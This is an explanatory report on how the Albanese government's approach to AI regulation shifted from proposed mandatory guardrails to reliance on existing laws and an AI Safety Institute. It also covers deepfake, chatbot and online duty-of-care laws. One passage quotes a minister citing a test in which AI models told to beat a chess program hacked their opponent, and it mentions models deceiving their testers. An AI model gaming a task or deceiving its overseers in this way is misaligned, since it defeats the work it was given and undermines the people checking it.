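# Anthony Albanese's government and Australia's approach to AI safety and regulation

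## From first consultation to a proposal for binding rules, 2022 to September 2024

Anthony Albanese has been Prime Minister of Australia since May 2022, and his government has changed its approach to AI law twice in that time. In September 2024 it proposed ten binding duties for organisations that build or use AI in high-risk settings. In December 2025 it dropped that plan and decided to rely on existing laws instead. In July 2026 Albanese announced a return to binding rules, this time for data centres and the companies that build the most advanced models.

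Albanese grew up in public housing in Sydney and earned an economics degree at the University of Sydney. He worked for the Labor Party, Australia's main centre-left party, before winning the seat of Grayndler in 1996. He was infrastructure minister in the Labor governments of 2007 to 2013 and became party leader in 2019. Voters re-elected his government in May 2025 with a larger majority.

Australia is a federation, and its 1901 Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament may make law. AI is not on the list, so a national AI law would have to rest on other powers, such as those over corporations, interstate trade and telecommunications. The states are responsible for most other matters, including hospitals, schools and most policing. The Prime Minister, state premiers and territory chief ministers usually coordinate policy through National Cabinet, but its agreements have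 no legal force until parliaments act on them. A federal bill also has to pass the Senate, where Labor has had no majority. Within the federal government, the industry minister was responsible for AI policy. Ed Husic held that post from June 2022 to May 2025 and was the public face of AI policy far more than Albanese was.

Two terms recur in the debate. "Frontier AI" generally means the most capable models, as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons explains in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024). A "general-purpose" model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is one that people can put to many uses, including uses its developer never planned. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, but many general-purpose models are small and far less capable. A few companies, nearly all of them outside Australia, build the frontier models, so any Australian rule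 for these models would apply mostly to imports.

### The 2023 consultation

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in a brief for its minister, dates government consultation on AI regulation from March 2022. Albanese took office two months later, so the first round began under his predecessor, Scott Morrison. The work that led to the guardrails started a year after that first consultation, following the release of ChatGPT. The government asked the National Science and Technology Council for a quick report on generative AI, which produces text and images. The Prime Minister chairs the council, and the Chief Scientist, then Cathy Foley, was its executive officer. According to Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, Julian Thomas and Jean Burgess co-led the report. They and their colleagues finished it in March 2023. One risk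 they raised was that a few mainly American companies controlled the resources needed to build such systems.

Husic published the report in June 2023 together with a discussion paper, also called *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The paper contained 20 questions for the public about gaps in Australian law, according to Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023). It drew more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also counted 345 people at online town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

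The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) reports that almost everyone consulted wanted the government to act. Respondents broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a single AI Act. Respondents named at least ten existing areas of law that might need changes. They also broadly accepted a "risk-based" approach, under which obligations increase with the danger of a use, though some doubted that anyone could predict those dangers well enough to sort systems into categories.

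The Gradient Institute, which researches responsible AI, made one of the sharper criticisms. It objected that the 2023 paper neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from certain frontier models. It also thought that broad risk categories would miss the dangers specific to each application, and that existing sector regulators should handle those dangers.

In its interim response, released on 17 January 2024, the government accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it happened, and it recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models. It committed only to considering whether mandatory safeguards were appropriate and, if so, how to introduce them. Husic talked as if the decision had already been made. "The days of self-regulation are gone," Husic (2024) told reporters in *Press conference on action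 to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, and he spoke of mandatory guardrails that the government would announce that year. In his opening remarks he said the government was trying to "harmonise wherever we can and localise where we should". Asked later whether Australia was behind, he said the European Union and Canada were still working through their own legislation.

The government would immediately develop a voluntary safety standard, work with industry on labelling AI-generated material, and set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) lists the law professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson as members of the group. Bill Simpson-Young of Gradient was also a member, so a critic of the 2023 paper contributed to its successor.

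The government budgeted much more for AI adoption than for regulation. The May 2024 Budget gave about $39.9 million over five years to AI policy and capability (all sums are in Australian dollars). Of the AI money in that Budget, $4.2 million was for clarifying and strengthening existing laws, with reviews of health, consumer and copyright law, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the proposals paper published that September. The previous year's Budget had contained $75.7 million for AI, most of it to help small firms adopt the technology, train graduates and expand the National AI Centre.

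### Bletchley and Seoul

Meanwhile, Australia signed two international declarations on AI safety. The first came from the summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and Husic represented Australia, as FST Media reported. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* affirms that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing, and this is the passage most relevant to regulation. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the outcome of a meeting on the second day, when a smaller group of governments, including Australia, discussed joint safety testing with ten AI companies. Australia's interim response described this outcome as an agreement to test the next generation of models.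 Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, joined the panel that oversaw the summit's scientific report on frontier AI.

On 21 May 2024, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to a declaration and an annex on safety science, and ministers agreed to a separate statement the next day (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). News coverage, such as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reported that ten governments and the European Union had agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The declaration's wording, in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), is softer. Leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions,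 and undertook to strive for cooperation between them. A country could do this without founding an institute, and neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement is legally binding. Australia had no institute when it signed, and the government did not announce one until November 2025.

### What the September 2024 paper proposed

Husic released the proposals paper on 5 September 2024 and allowed four weeks for comment. The department argued that Australian law mostly applies to the organisation that uses an AI system, after something has gone wrong, and has few rules for the people who design and train it. The department said this gap matters more for AI than for ordinary software because AI systems act fast and at scale, and because outsiders often cannot trace how a system reached its output. It wanted preventive duties like those Australia already has for medicines and medical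 devices.

The paper gives real examples of harm, but most are from overseas: a hiring program at Amazon that favoured men, a wrongful arrest in the United States after a false facial-recognition match, and an exam-grading algorithm in Britain. The clearest Australian example is generative tools trained on First Nations artworks without the artists' permission. The larger fear was that people might lose control of autonomous systems, but the department said the likelihood and severity of this remained unclear because there was little research.

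**What counts as high-risk.** The department proposed a set of principles instead of a list. An organisation would ask whether its use of AI could harm:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant to them
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law

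It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm would be. This last step matters a great deal, since almost any software could affect one of the five. The European Union and Canada had instead named particular uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. With a list of uses, a firm knows whether the rules apply to it, but some harmless uses are covered too. Principles adapt better to new technology, but firms have to judge for themselves whether they are covered. The department asked for views on which approach was better. It also proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

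**General-purpose models.** The test above starts with how a system is used, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The department worried that by the time anyone could foresee a particular harm, it might be too late to prevent it. So it proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which it defined, borrowing from Canada, as models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes.

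Read literally, the definition is so broad that it covers a modest free model that a student adapts at home as well as the most powerful system in the world. The department seems to have seen the problem, because it also asked whether the duties should apply to all such models, only to those above a threshold of computing power (it mentioned 10^25 or 10^26 operations), or only to those that a scientific panel selected. The European Union had already adopted two tiers, with light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

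**The ten guardrails.** In plain words, an organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, covering who is responsible for what, how staff get their training and how the organisation will comply.
2. Identify the risks, reduce them, and keep watching for new ones.
3. Secure the system and govern its data: obtain the data legally, know and disclose where it came from, and check it for quality and bias.
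4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure people can understand the system and step in, or at least review and reverse its decisions later.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI, and make best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable.
7. Give people whom the system affects badly a way to complain and to contest the result.
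8. Share information along the supply chain, so that each organisation can manage its part of the risk.
9. Keep records that let an outsider check compliance, and hand them to the authorities on request.
10. Complete a "conformity assessment", a check that the organisation has met the guardrails, before release and periodically after that.

Developers of general-purpose models would also have to attack their own models to look for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government. The tenth guardrail was perhaps the least settled. The department left open whether developers could assess themselves or would need a third party or a regulator to do it, and it conceded that Australia might not have enough qualified assessors at first.

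The department gave the example of a service that scans job applicants' CVs and determines who is suitable. Such a service would be high-risk because it can shut a person out of work and discriminate against a whole group. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be high-risk.

The vendor is the developer, and most of its duties would fall before the first sale. It would have to work out how the ranking could hurt applicants, trace where its training CVs came from, and check them for bias. Then it would test the model, for instance by comparing its accuracy for men and women. It would also have to make sure recruiters could understand and override a ranking, document the product's limits for customers, keep technical records, and complete the conformity assessment. If the vendor had built its product on another company's general-purpose model, that company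 would have its own duties.

The retailer is the deployer. It would follow the vendor's instructions, train the recruiters who read the rankings, tell applicants that AI played a part, and give rejected applicants a way to complain and enough information to do so effectively. If its recruiters noticed the software marking down people with career breaks, the retailer would have to tell the vendor. Retraining the software on its own past hires could require a new conformity assessment. It might also make the retailer a developer, and the department asked for advice on when changes to a system should have that effect.

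Discrimination law would apply to both firms as before. The guardrails would mainly give applicants notice and evidence. Without the guardrails, a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the choice, and would struggle to prove bias even if they did.

### Three ways to make the duties law

The department offered three legal routes and did not formally pick one.

The lightest option was to write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already knew those laws, a firm in a single sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn as it went. Britain's Conservative government had taken a similar approach in 2023. But each regulator might define terms in its own way, or decide that AI was not a priority. Preventive duties could apply only in sectors where the law already allowed them. The department also expected regulatory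 silos and a heavier burden on firms working across several sectors.

A framework law would set out the definitions and guardrails in a single statute, and other laws would apply them by referring to it. Existing regulators would enforce them with their existing penalties. This would resolve the inconsistent definitions, but it would not extend any regulator's powers, so developers whom current regulators cannot reach would remain outside their authority. Many agencies would also have to amend their laws at about the same time.

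The third option was a single AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. It was the only option that would clearly cover developers, and it would make enforcement consistent across the economy. But it could duplicate existing obligations, complicate relations between regulators, and take time and money to set up. To address this, the department suggested letting a sector's own law prevail wherever it already met the standard, as Canada's bill would for medical devices. Canada's Parliament had not passed that bill, so the model was untested.

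The department's analysis leans towards the AI Act. The department wrote that the sector-by-sector route was likely to make existing gaps worse, and it thought good drafting could address two of the Act's three drawbacks. The case for the Act is even stronger for general-purpose models, because the other two routes would tend to miss the companies that develop them.

### The voluntary standard and the reception

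On the same day, the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which took effect immediately. It also has ten guardrails, and the first nine closely match the proposed duties. The tenth asks organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, whereas the proposed mandatory version would require a conformity assessment. The Standard carries no penalties, and an organisation can apply it to AI at any level of risk, as Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) note in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*. Husic presented it as a head start on the binding rules. An industry survey that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) publicised that day found that Australian organisations had adopted an average of only 12 of 38 responsible AI practices.

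Some business groups were more supportive than the 2023 split would suggest. The Australian Information Industry Association's *AIIA Welcomes Australian Government's AI Mandatory Guardrails Proposal and Voluntary Standard* (2024) urged quick adoption of the guardrails, before the next election. The association had taken part in the expert group, which may partly explain its support. A month later, its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) still backed clear, risk-based rules but wanted them flexible enough not to hold back innovation. The payments industry body AusPayNet also gave general support in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

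Support was firmer outside business. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney said in *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024) that the community needed more effective legal protection. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) judged the government's paper thoughtfully prepared. The government also now acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm, including through weapons, which was the important change for people worried about extreme risks. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary on the consultation, calls this acknowledgement a substantial increase in maturity over the 2023 paper.

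The remaining business objections were about cost, duplication and lost innovation. The government answered that low-risk uses would stay largely free of new duties, that small firms might have less paperwork, and that the guardrails would follow foreign rules where possible so that exporters did not face two regimes. On innovation, Husic had argued in January that medicines and airlines keep improving under strict regulation. Regulators approve a medicine for a stated purpose, so the comparison suits a CV-screening tool better than a general-purpose model, which has many uses.

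His other argument was economic. Husic (2024) said in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* that Australia needed wider use of AI and had to build trust to get it. He argued that Australians' distrust of AI was slowing its uptake and that rules would build trust. It is plausible that distrust was slowing uptake. The department also predicted that binding rules would raise adoption by more than their cost would lower it, but it asserted this more than it showed it.

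Comment closed on 4 October 2024. The department received over 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*. An election was due by May 2025, and the government had not chosen among the three routes or published a bill.

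## Why the government chose existing laws instead, late 2024 to March 2026

In November 2024, seven weeks after comment on the guardrails closed, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence urged the government to put them into law. The Senate had set up the committee that March, with Labor senator Tony Sheldon as chair. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) contains the committee's 13 recommendations. The main one was a dedicated AI law for the whole economy, which the industry department had seemed to favour in September.

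The committee also took positions on two questions the department had left open. It wanted to define high-risk uses by general principles and add a list of named examples, which would give firms some of the certainty of the European approach without excluding new cases. It wanted that list to include general-purpose models. Startup Daily reported that Sheldon named ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. A company that built a language model would then have to meet the high-risk obligations however its customers used it. The recommendation had no size threshold, so as worded it would have covered even small models.

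In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds of the Coalition, the centre-right opposition, called an AI law a last resort for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close, because they expected such a law to reduce productivity. They also opposed treating all AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk. But they called the government's inaction "a disgrace", since the government had admitted in January 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm. A year later, Labor adopted a position on an AI law very close to the Coalition's.

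The Australian Greens thought the focus on high-risk AI was too narrow because everyday uses also carry risks, and they asked for a national strategy. The independent senator David Pocock mainly wanted faster action. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported every recommendation but called for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and a national AI safety centre in the next Budget. He quoted Greg Sadler, head of Good Ancestors, an Australian group that campaigns on catastrophic risks. Sadler had told the committee that the existing National AI Centre worked on adoption, which competes with safety, and that Australia needed a separate institute like Britain's.

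The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the report. It grouped the recommendations by theme and described what it was doing under each. It listed the three recommendations about an AI law under "AI safety and regulation", but neither accepted nor rejected them. Readers had to infer the refusal from a statement that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The government also did not say whether it regarded language models as high-risk, or why it no longer held its January 2024 view about the weakness of existing law.

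### New ministers and a productivity agenda

The government had changed course long before it replied. After the May 2025 election, Ed Husic, the minister most committed to binding rules, lost his place in the ministry in a contest between Labor factions that had little to do with AI. Senator Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio, and Andrew Charlton, an economist, became assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, became more prominent in the debate.

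On 14 June 2025, Read and Coorey (2025) reported in the Australian Financial Review that Chalmers backed light-touch regulation and was more interested in AI's effect on productivity than in guardrails. Albanese was in Seattle that day to welcome Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in Australian data centres over five years (Albanese, 2025, *Amazon data centre investment in Australia*). He told reporters there that his agenda for the new term was "very much about productivity".

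The formal advice against the guardrails came two months later, in August 2025, from the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy. Chalmers had asked the Commission in December 2024 to find reforms that would raise productivity. The interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) recommended AI-specific rules only where regulators could not adapt existing frameworks and a technology-neutral rule, one that applies to conduct whatever tool a person uses, was not feasible. The Commission wanted the government to review the law for gaps, one use of AI at a time, and assess how much risk AI added in each case. It recommended pausing work on the guardrails until those reviews were complete.

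The commissioners began their economic case with published studies, which estimated that AI would raise multifactor productivity by 0.5% to 13% over ten years. Multifactor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. After examining the studies' assumptions, the commissioners judged that a gain above 2.3% was likely, though very uncertain. They translated this into about 4.3% more output per unit of labour. The Productivity Commission's announcement of the interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, put the likely addition to the economy at more than $116 billion over the decade.

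Ministers often quoted the $116 billion figure, which is an estimate of what AI might add to the economy. It does not measure how much of that gain the guardrails would have prevented, and the case against them depends on that amount. On that question, the commissioners relied partly on evidence that Europe's general privacy law had been costly and had reduced innovation, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*. That law covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, so it is only loosely comparable to duties for high-risk AI. In 2024 the industry department had predicted that binding rules would instead increase adoption by building trust.

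The media union, MEAA, raised another objection to the economics in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), disputing the assumption that higher productivity automatically leads to higher wages. If the union is right, even a large productivity gain from AI might do little for the workers bearing the risks.

Chalmers set out his own view just before a national economic roundtable held in Canberra from 19 to 21 August. In The Guardian's *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution* (2025), he wrote that the government wanted enough regulation to keep Australians safe but otherwise "as little as possible", so that companies could innovate. He was more open about the uncertainty than some of his colleagues, citing one estimate that AI would raise productivity by only 0.7% over a decade alongside private forecasts up to 30 times higher. He listed five next steps,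 none of which was a new AI law: building confidence in AI, training workers, attracting data infrastructure, developing local capability and competition, and improving public services.

Labor had not yet agreed on a position. The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* (2025) described Husic's plan for a standalone act, the productivity minister Andrew Leigh's preference for light intervention, and Chalmers's "sensible middle path". Ayres still said legislation was possible and wanted unions to have more say. The Coalition's Andrew Bragg complained that Labor had too many positions to count, and said regulators should first report on how well they were enforcing existing law.

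Husic, by then a backbencher, still favoured a single act, the only one of the 2024 options that would clearly have covered the companies that develop AI models. His former colleagues responded mostly with economic arguments and by saying that Australia already had strong laws, but neither response addressed how to regulate those developers.

The order of events suggests that ministers were already inclined against the guardrails before the Commission gave its advice. Chalmers had stated his preference in June, before the interim report, and Albanese had already made productivity the theme of the term. The advice gave ministers an independent economic argument for their position.

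### What Albanese said about AI

During 2025, Albanese rarely discussed how to regulate AI and usually talked about jobs and growth. When a journalist in Seattle asked about white-collar workers whose jobs AI might replace, he replied that the task was to ensure that AI "works in the interests of people" (*Press conference*). He recalled packing shelves at a department store, where staff had to learn to lift heavy weights safely, and contrasted it with an Amazon warehouse where computers had removed much of the physical strain. He also mentioned an Australian patient whose epileptic episodes had fallen from as many as three a day to three a year with the help of AI. He said that new technology always carried risks, but that he was convinced Australia could manage them.

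In *Australia's economic outlook*, a speech on growth, Albanese similarly said he wanted skills and investment to make AI "a contributor, not a competitor". In August he called AI "complex" and stressed the importance of copyright, but he also wanted the productivity gains.

In September 2025, Albanese addressed the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He did not mention AI by name in the speech, *Australia's national statement* (Albanese, 2025). The closest he came was a reference to autocracies that use "new technology" to undermine trust in democracy. In his other speech that day, *Protecting children in the Digital Age*, he promoted Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. He mentioned deepfake pornography in passing, but the campaign was about social media and is little evidence of his views on advanced AI.

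Albanese discussed AI with reporters after one asked whether adults should be able to opt out of social media algorithms. *Doorstop* (Albanese and Wells, 2025) records his answer that AI was "something that we're all grappling with" and that cabinets around the world were looking at it. He said technological change could be liberating, but governments had to ensure that unintended consequences did not outweigh the benefits. He made no proposal and handed over to his communications minister, Anika Wells. Four days later, in Liverpool, he told delegates that in an era of AI their parties had to "stand up for secure jobs and fair wages" (*Address to UK Labour Conference*).

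Foreign minister Penny Wong gave the strongest Australian warning about AI at the UN in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025). She said that AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems "challenges the future of humanity", that leaders must never delegate decisions of life and death to machines, and that standards were needed to make AI safe and secure. She was speaking about war and disinformation, though, and proposed no duties for AI companies in Australia.

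At the third international AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, Australia signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement did not commit Australia to new domestic law. On the summit's opening day, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which describes a joint international test of how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the paper, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test, and Australia, which did not yet have a safety institute, contributed with the help of CSIRO researchers.

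### The National AI Plan

In October 2025, Charlton previewed the government's plan in *2025 AI Leadership Summit* (Charlton, 2025). He presented it as the answer to three questions: how Australia could capture the economic opportunity, how everyone could share in it, and how the government could limit the harm. On limiting harm, he pointed to Australia's "strong" consumer, privacy, online safety and competition laws. At the same time, he launched new voluntary guidance with six practices for organisations that use AI.

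The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Its three goals match Charlton's questions:

- **Capture the opportunity** by building digital infrastructure, supporting Australian AI companies and attracting investment.
- **Spread the benefits** by helping small firms adopt AI, training workers and improving public services.
- **Keep Australians safe** through law, responsible practice and work with other countries.

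The first goal had the most money behind it, much of it private. By the Australian Government's count, Australia attracted US$6.7 billion of data centre investment in 2024, the second-highest total in the world. Under the second goal, ministers promised to keep business and unions in regular talks about AI at work. In their reply to the Senate, they also took some reassurance from a government study, which found that only 4% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation and projected that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The study assessed the capabilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it provides little information about what newer systems can do.

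On safety, the government reasoned that most harmful conduct is already illegal whichever tool a person uses. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether an employee or a model rejects the applicant. Privacy, consumer, workplace and discrimination laws apply across the economy, and regulators already know how to enforce them. Ministers would keep those laws, watch for new risks and act on specific gaps, as they had done with sexual deepfakes. This avoids placing a second set of duties on firms that existing law already covers, and avoids the need for a general definition of high-risk AI, which had been one of the hardest parts of the guardrails proposal.

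As the department had identified in 2024, the weakness is that many of these laws apply after harm has occurred, and to the organisation using the system. In the department's CV-screening example, the Plan gave the retailer no new duty to tell applicants about the software, and the vendor no duty to test it for bias before selling it.

The Plan ended the proposal to apply the guardrails across the whole economy. Eight days after the Plan's release, the Productivity Commission submitted its final report to the Treasurer. In it, the commission calls the guardrails the government's "previous proposal" and groups them with the European Union's AI Act as the kind of law to consider only as a last resort. It omitted its August recommendation to pause the guardrails, presumably because the government had already dropped the proposal. The commissioners still wanted the government to finish, publish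 and act on its reviews of gaps in the law as soon as possible. The government had chosen to rely on existing law before completing those reviews, even though that policy depends heavily on them.

### The AI Safety Institute

On 25 November 2025, a week before the Plan, Ayres announced an AI Safety Institute, due to open in early 2026. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*, for the news agency AAP, that the institute replaced an advisory body the government had announced in 2024, which was expected to develop the guardrails.

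Supporters had been asking for an AI safety institute for more than a year. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* describes the group's request for a body that would evaluate advanced systems, fund or carry out safety research and work with foreign partners. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* claimed that Australia was the only signatory yet to meet its commitments under the Seoul declaration. That claim was too strong, because the declaration did not require signatories to found an institute, but Australia had clearly moved more slowly than its partners.

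The government set aside $29.8 million for the institute over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute monitors and tests frontier models, advises ministers and regulators on whether the law is keeping up, and works with similar bodies overseas. It is part of the industry department and has no enforcement powers. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a model, it can tell the company, the minister and any regulator with relevant powers.

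Union leaders welcomed the institute, perhaps expecting more than it could do. techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* quotes one who praised a commitment to give the institute the capability to hold developers accountable to Australian law. The institute can help with this by giving evidence to regulators. The Finance Sector Union had wanted more in 2024, when it backed the Senate committee's call for a dedicated AI law, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee's key AI enforcement recommendations*. The government responded to unions with consultation, through continuing talks with employers and an inquiry into whether minimum employment standards suit the changing nature of work.

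The budget also drew criticism. Dudley-Nicholson compared it with $120 million a year for Britain's institute and $50 million over five years for Canada's. On those figures, Australia spends about $7.5 million a year, three-quarters of Canada's amount and about a sixteenth of Britain's. Pocock raised the gap at a Senate hearing in 2026 and said the government was out of step with public concern about AI. He also asked why it had not announced that Kate Conroy, who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, had been appointed the institute's general manager. Ayres replied that the institute had received substantial funding, that Britain and Canada also housed theirs within departments, and that the capability would "evolve over time". His comparison with Britain and Canada addressed the institute's independence more than its funding.

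Some safety researchers were more worried about the government's priorities. Hunter Jay directs the Sydney AI Safety Space and had made a submission to the Senate inquiry. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay welcomed the institute but argued that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk and might not understand the danger. Ministers had not dismissed extreme risks altogether. In their reply to the Senate, they cited a Home Affairs assessment that AI would almost certainly amplify national security threats, and a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. They also promised to consider further action as frontier models improved, but set no test for when it would become necessary.

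By mid-2026, Charlton was describing the risks in terms much closer to the critics'. He said in a speech that AI systems were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and that governments should deal with such behaviour while it was still confined to laboratories. He cited a test in which models told to beat a powerful chess program hacked their opponent instead. According to AAP, he warned that a system pursuing goals slightly different from its designers' could become a public safety problem once it was screening welfare claims or managing a power grid.

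He also reported that the institute had begun testing some of the most powerful models. Conroy had started in May, and Professor Paul Salmon was due to join as head of safety research in July. The Busselton-Dunsborough Times reported that the institute planned to work with the Gradient Institute to study AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and with CSIRO on how people can oversee AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* says Australia works with frontier companies under memorandums of understanding and has contributed to joint international tests of AI agents.

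This work covers the risks that existing laws handle least well. Courts can apply consumer or discrimination law when a business harms a customer, but a model that deceives its testers may not have harmed anyone yet. The institute might detect the deception, but in mid-2026 it still had no power to make the developer fix it.

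## Laws and rules for particular harms, 2023 to 2026

Several existing laws were still changing when the National AI Plan chose to rely on them. Between 2023 and 2026 Parliament passed new statutes for particular harms, and ministers promised others. By December 2026 the criminal offences for sexual deepfakes were in force. Parliament had also passed a broad safety duty for online services, but its main obligations would probably not take effect for another year. Rules for automated decisions by federal agencies did not yet exist, more than three years after a royal commission recommended them.

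### Sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots

A sexual deepfake is an image or video made or altered with software to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. Sharing one online without that person's consent has been a federal crime since September 2024. Mondaq's *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* explains that the offence covers images and videos of adults, but not sound alone. Other laws already covered material showing children. The offence applies only if the sender knows that the person does not consent, or is reckless about whether they do.

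The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made the deepfake, according to the Australian Government. The *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* sets the same seven-year maximum for people who already have three or more civil penalty orders for certain breaches of the Online Safety Act. All of these offences require sharing, so someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and never sends it commits no offence under the 2024 Act, although some states have made creation a crime as well.

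Victims can also seek help from the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, who can order the removal of intimate images and seek civil penalties against offenders in court. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* reports one such case from September 2025.

The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has also acted against the services that produce the images. "Nudify" sites take a photograph of a clothed person and generate a naked version. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose sites Australians were visiting about 100,000 times a month. People had used the sites to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. By November, according to eSafety, the company had withdrawn three services from Australia, though they later returned under new owners and with age checks. In May 2026 eSafety gave another popular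 service 14 days to comply, and it and two associated services went offline for Australians. According to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, the seven most-used services had by then all left Australia or taken steps to comply.

The codes that eSafety enforced in 2026 only require a service to keep children out. Under them, a site that checks its users' ages can go on making fake nudes for adults, even though Inman Grant says these services have "absolutely no positive use case". The government promised in September 2025 to ban them. New powers took effect in early December 2026, and Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the Commissioner can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that exist, or are mainly used, to make fake nudes.

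eSafety also regulated companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or romantic partner. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to four providers, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. It published their answers in March 2026. None of the four had meaningful age checks, and most relied on users to state their own age. Three did not direct users to crisis support when a conversation turned to self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. In a separate survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used a companion chatbot, from which eSafety estimated a national total of about 200,000 children.

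Binding codes now require these companies either to stop their chatbots producing sexually explicit material or to check users' ages. They must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to $49.5 million. Some providers acted without being fined. Character.AI introduced age checks and removed open-ended chat for users under 18, and Chub AI left Australia. Chai began charging for access, which is at best an indirect way of keeping children out.

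### The digital duty of care

Most of these rules target one kind of material or service, but the Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, is broader. It requires online services, including games, apps and AI chatbots, to look for foreseeable harms and reduce them before anyone complains. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) lists yearly written risk assessments, stronger protections for under-18s and a right for users to switch off algorithmic feeds.

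The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed an amendment that directly concerns chatbots, and the government supported it. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that services must protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Children may still use chatbots.

Albanese campaigned for the law more visibly than for anything else in this area. At the draft's launch in September, one speaker recalled Albanese describing the policy as "government support" rather than government control (Australian Government, *Press conference, Canberra*). When the law passed, he told Parliament that it protected children by "placing the onus on the tech platforms" (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The 2024 guardrails for high-risk AI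 in general, which the government had since dropped, rested on the same reasoning.

The Greens gave the government the votes it needed in the Senate in return for two large changes. The maximum penalty rose from $109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue, and people who suffer harm gained a way to sue, whereas the original draft had left enforcement to the regulator. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes Tina Popa, a law lecturer who doubts that fines alone would always change the behaviour of the largest companies. The law does not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website.

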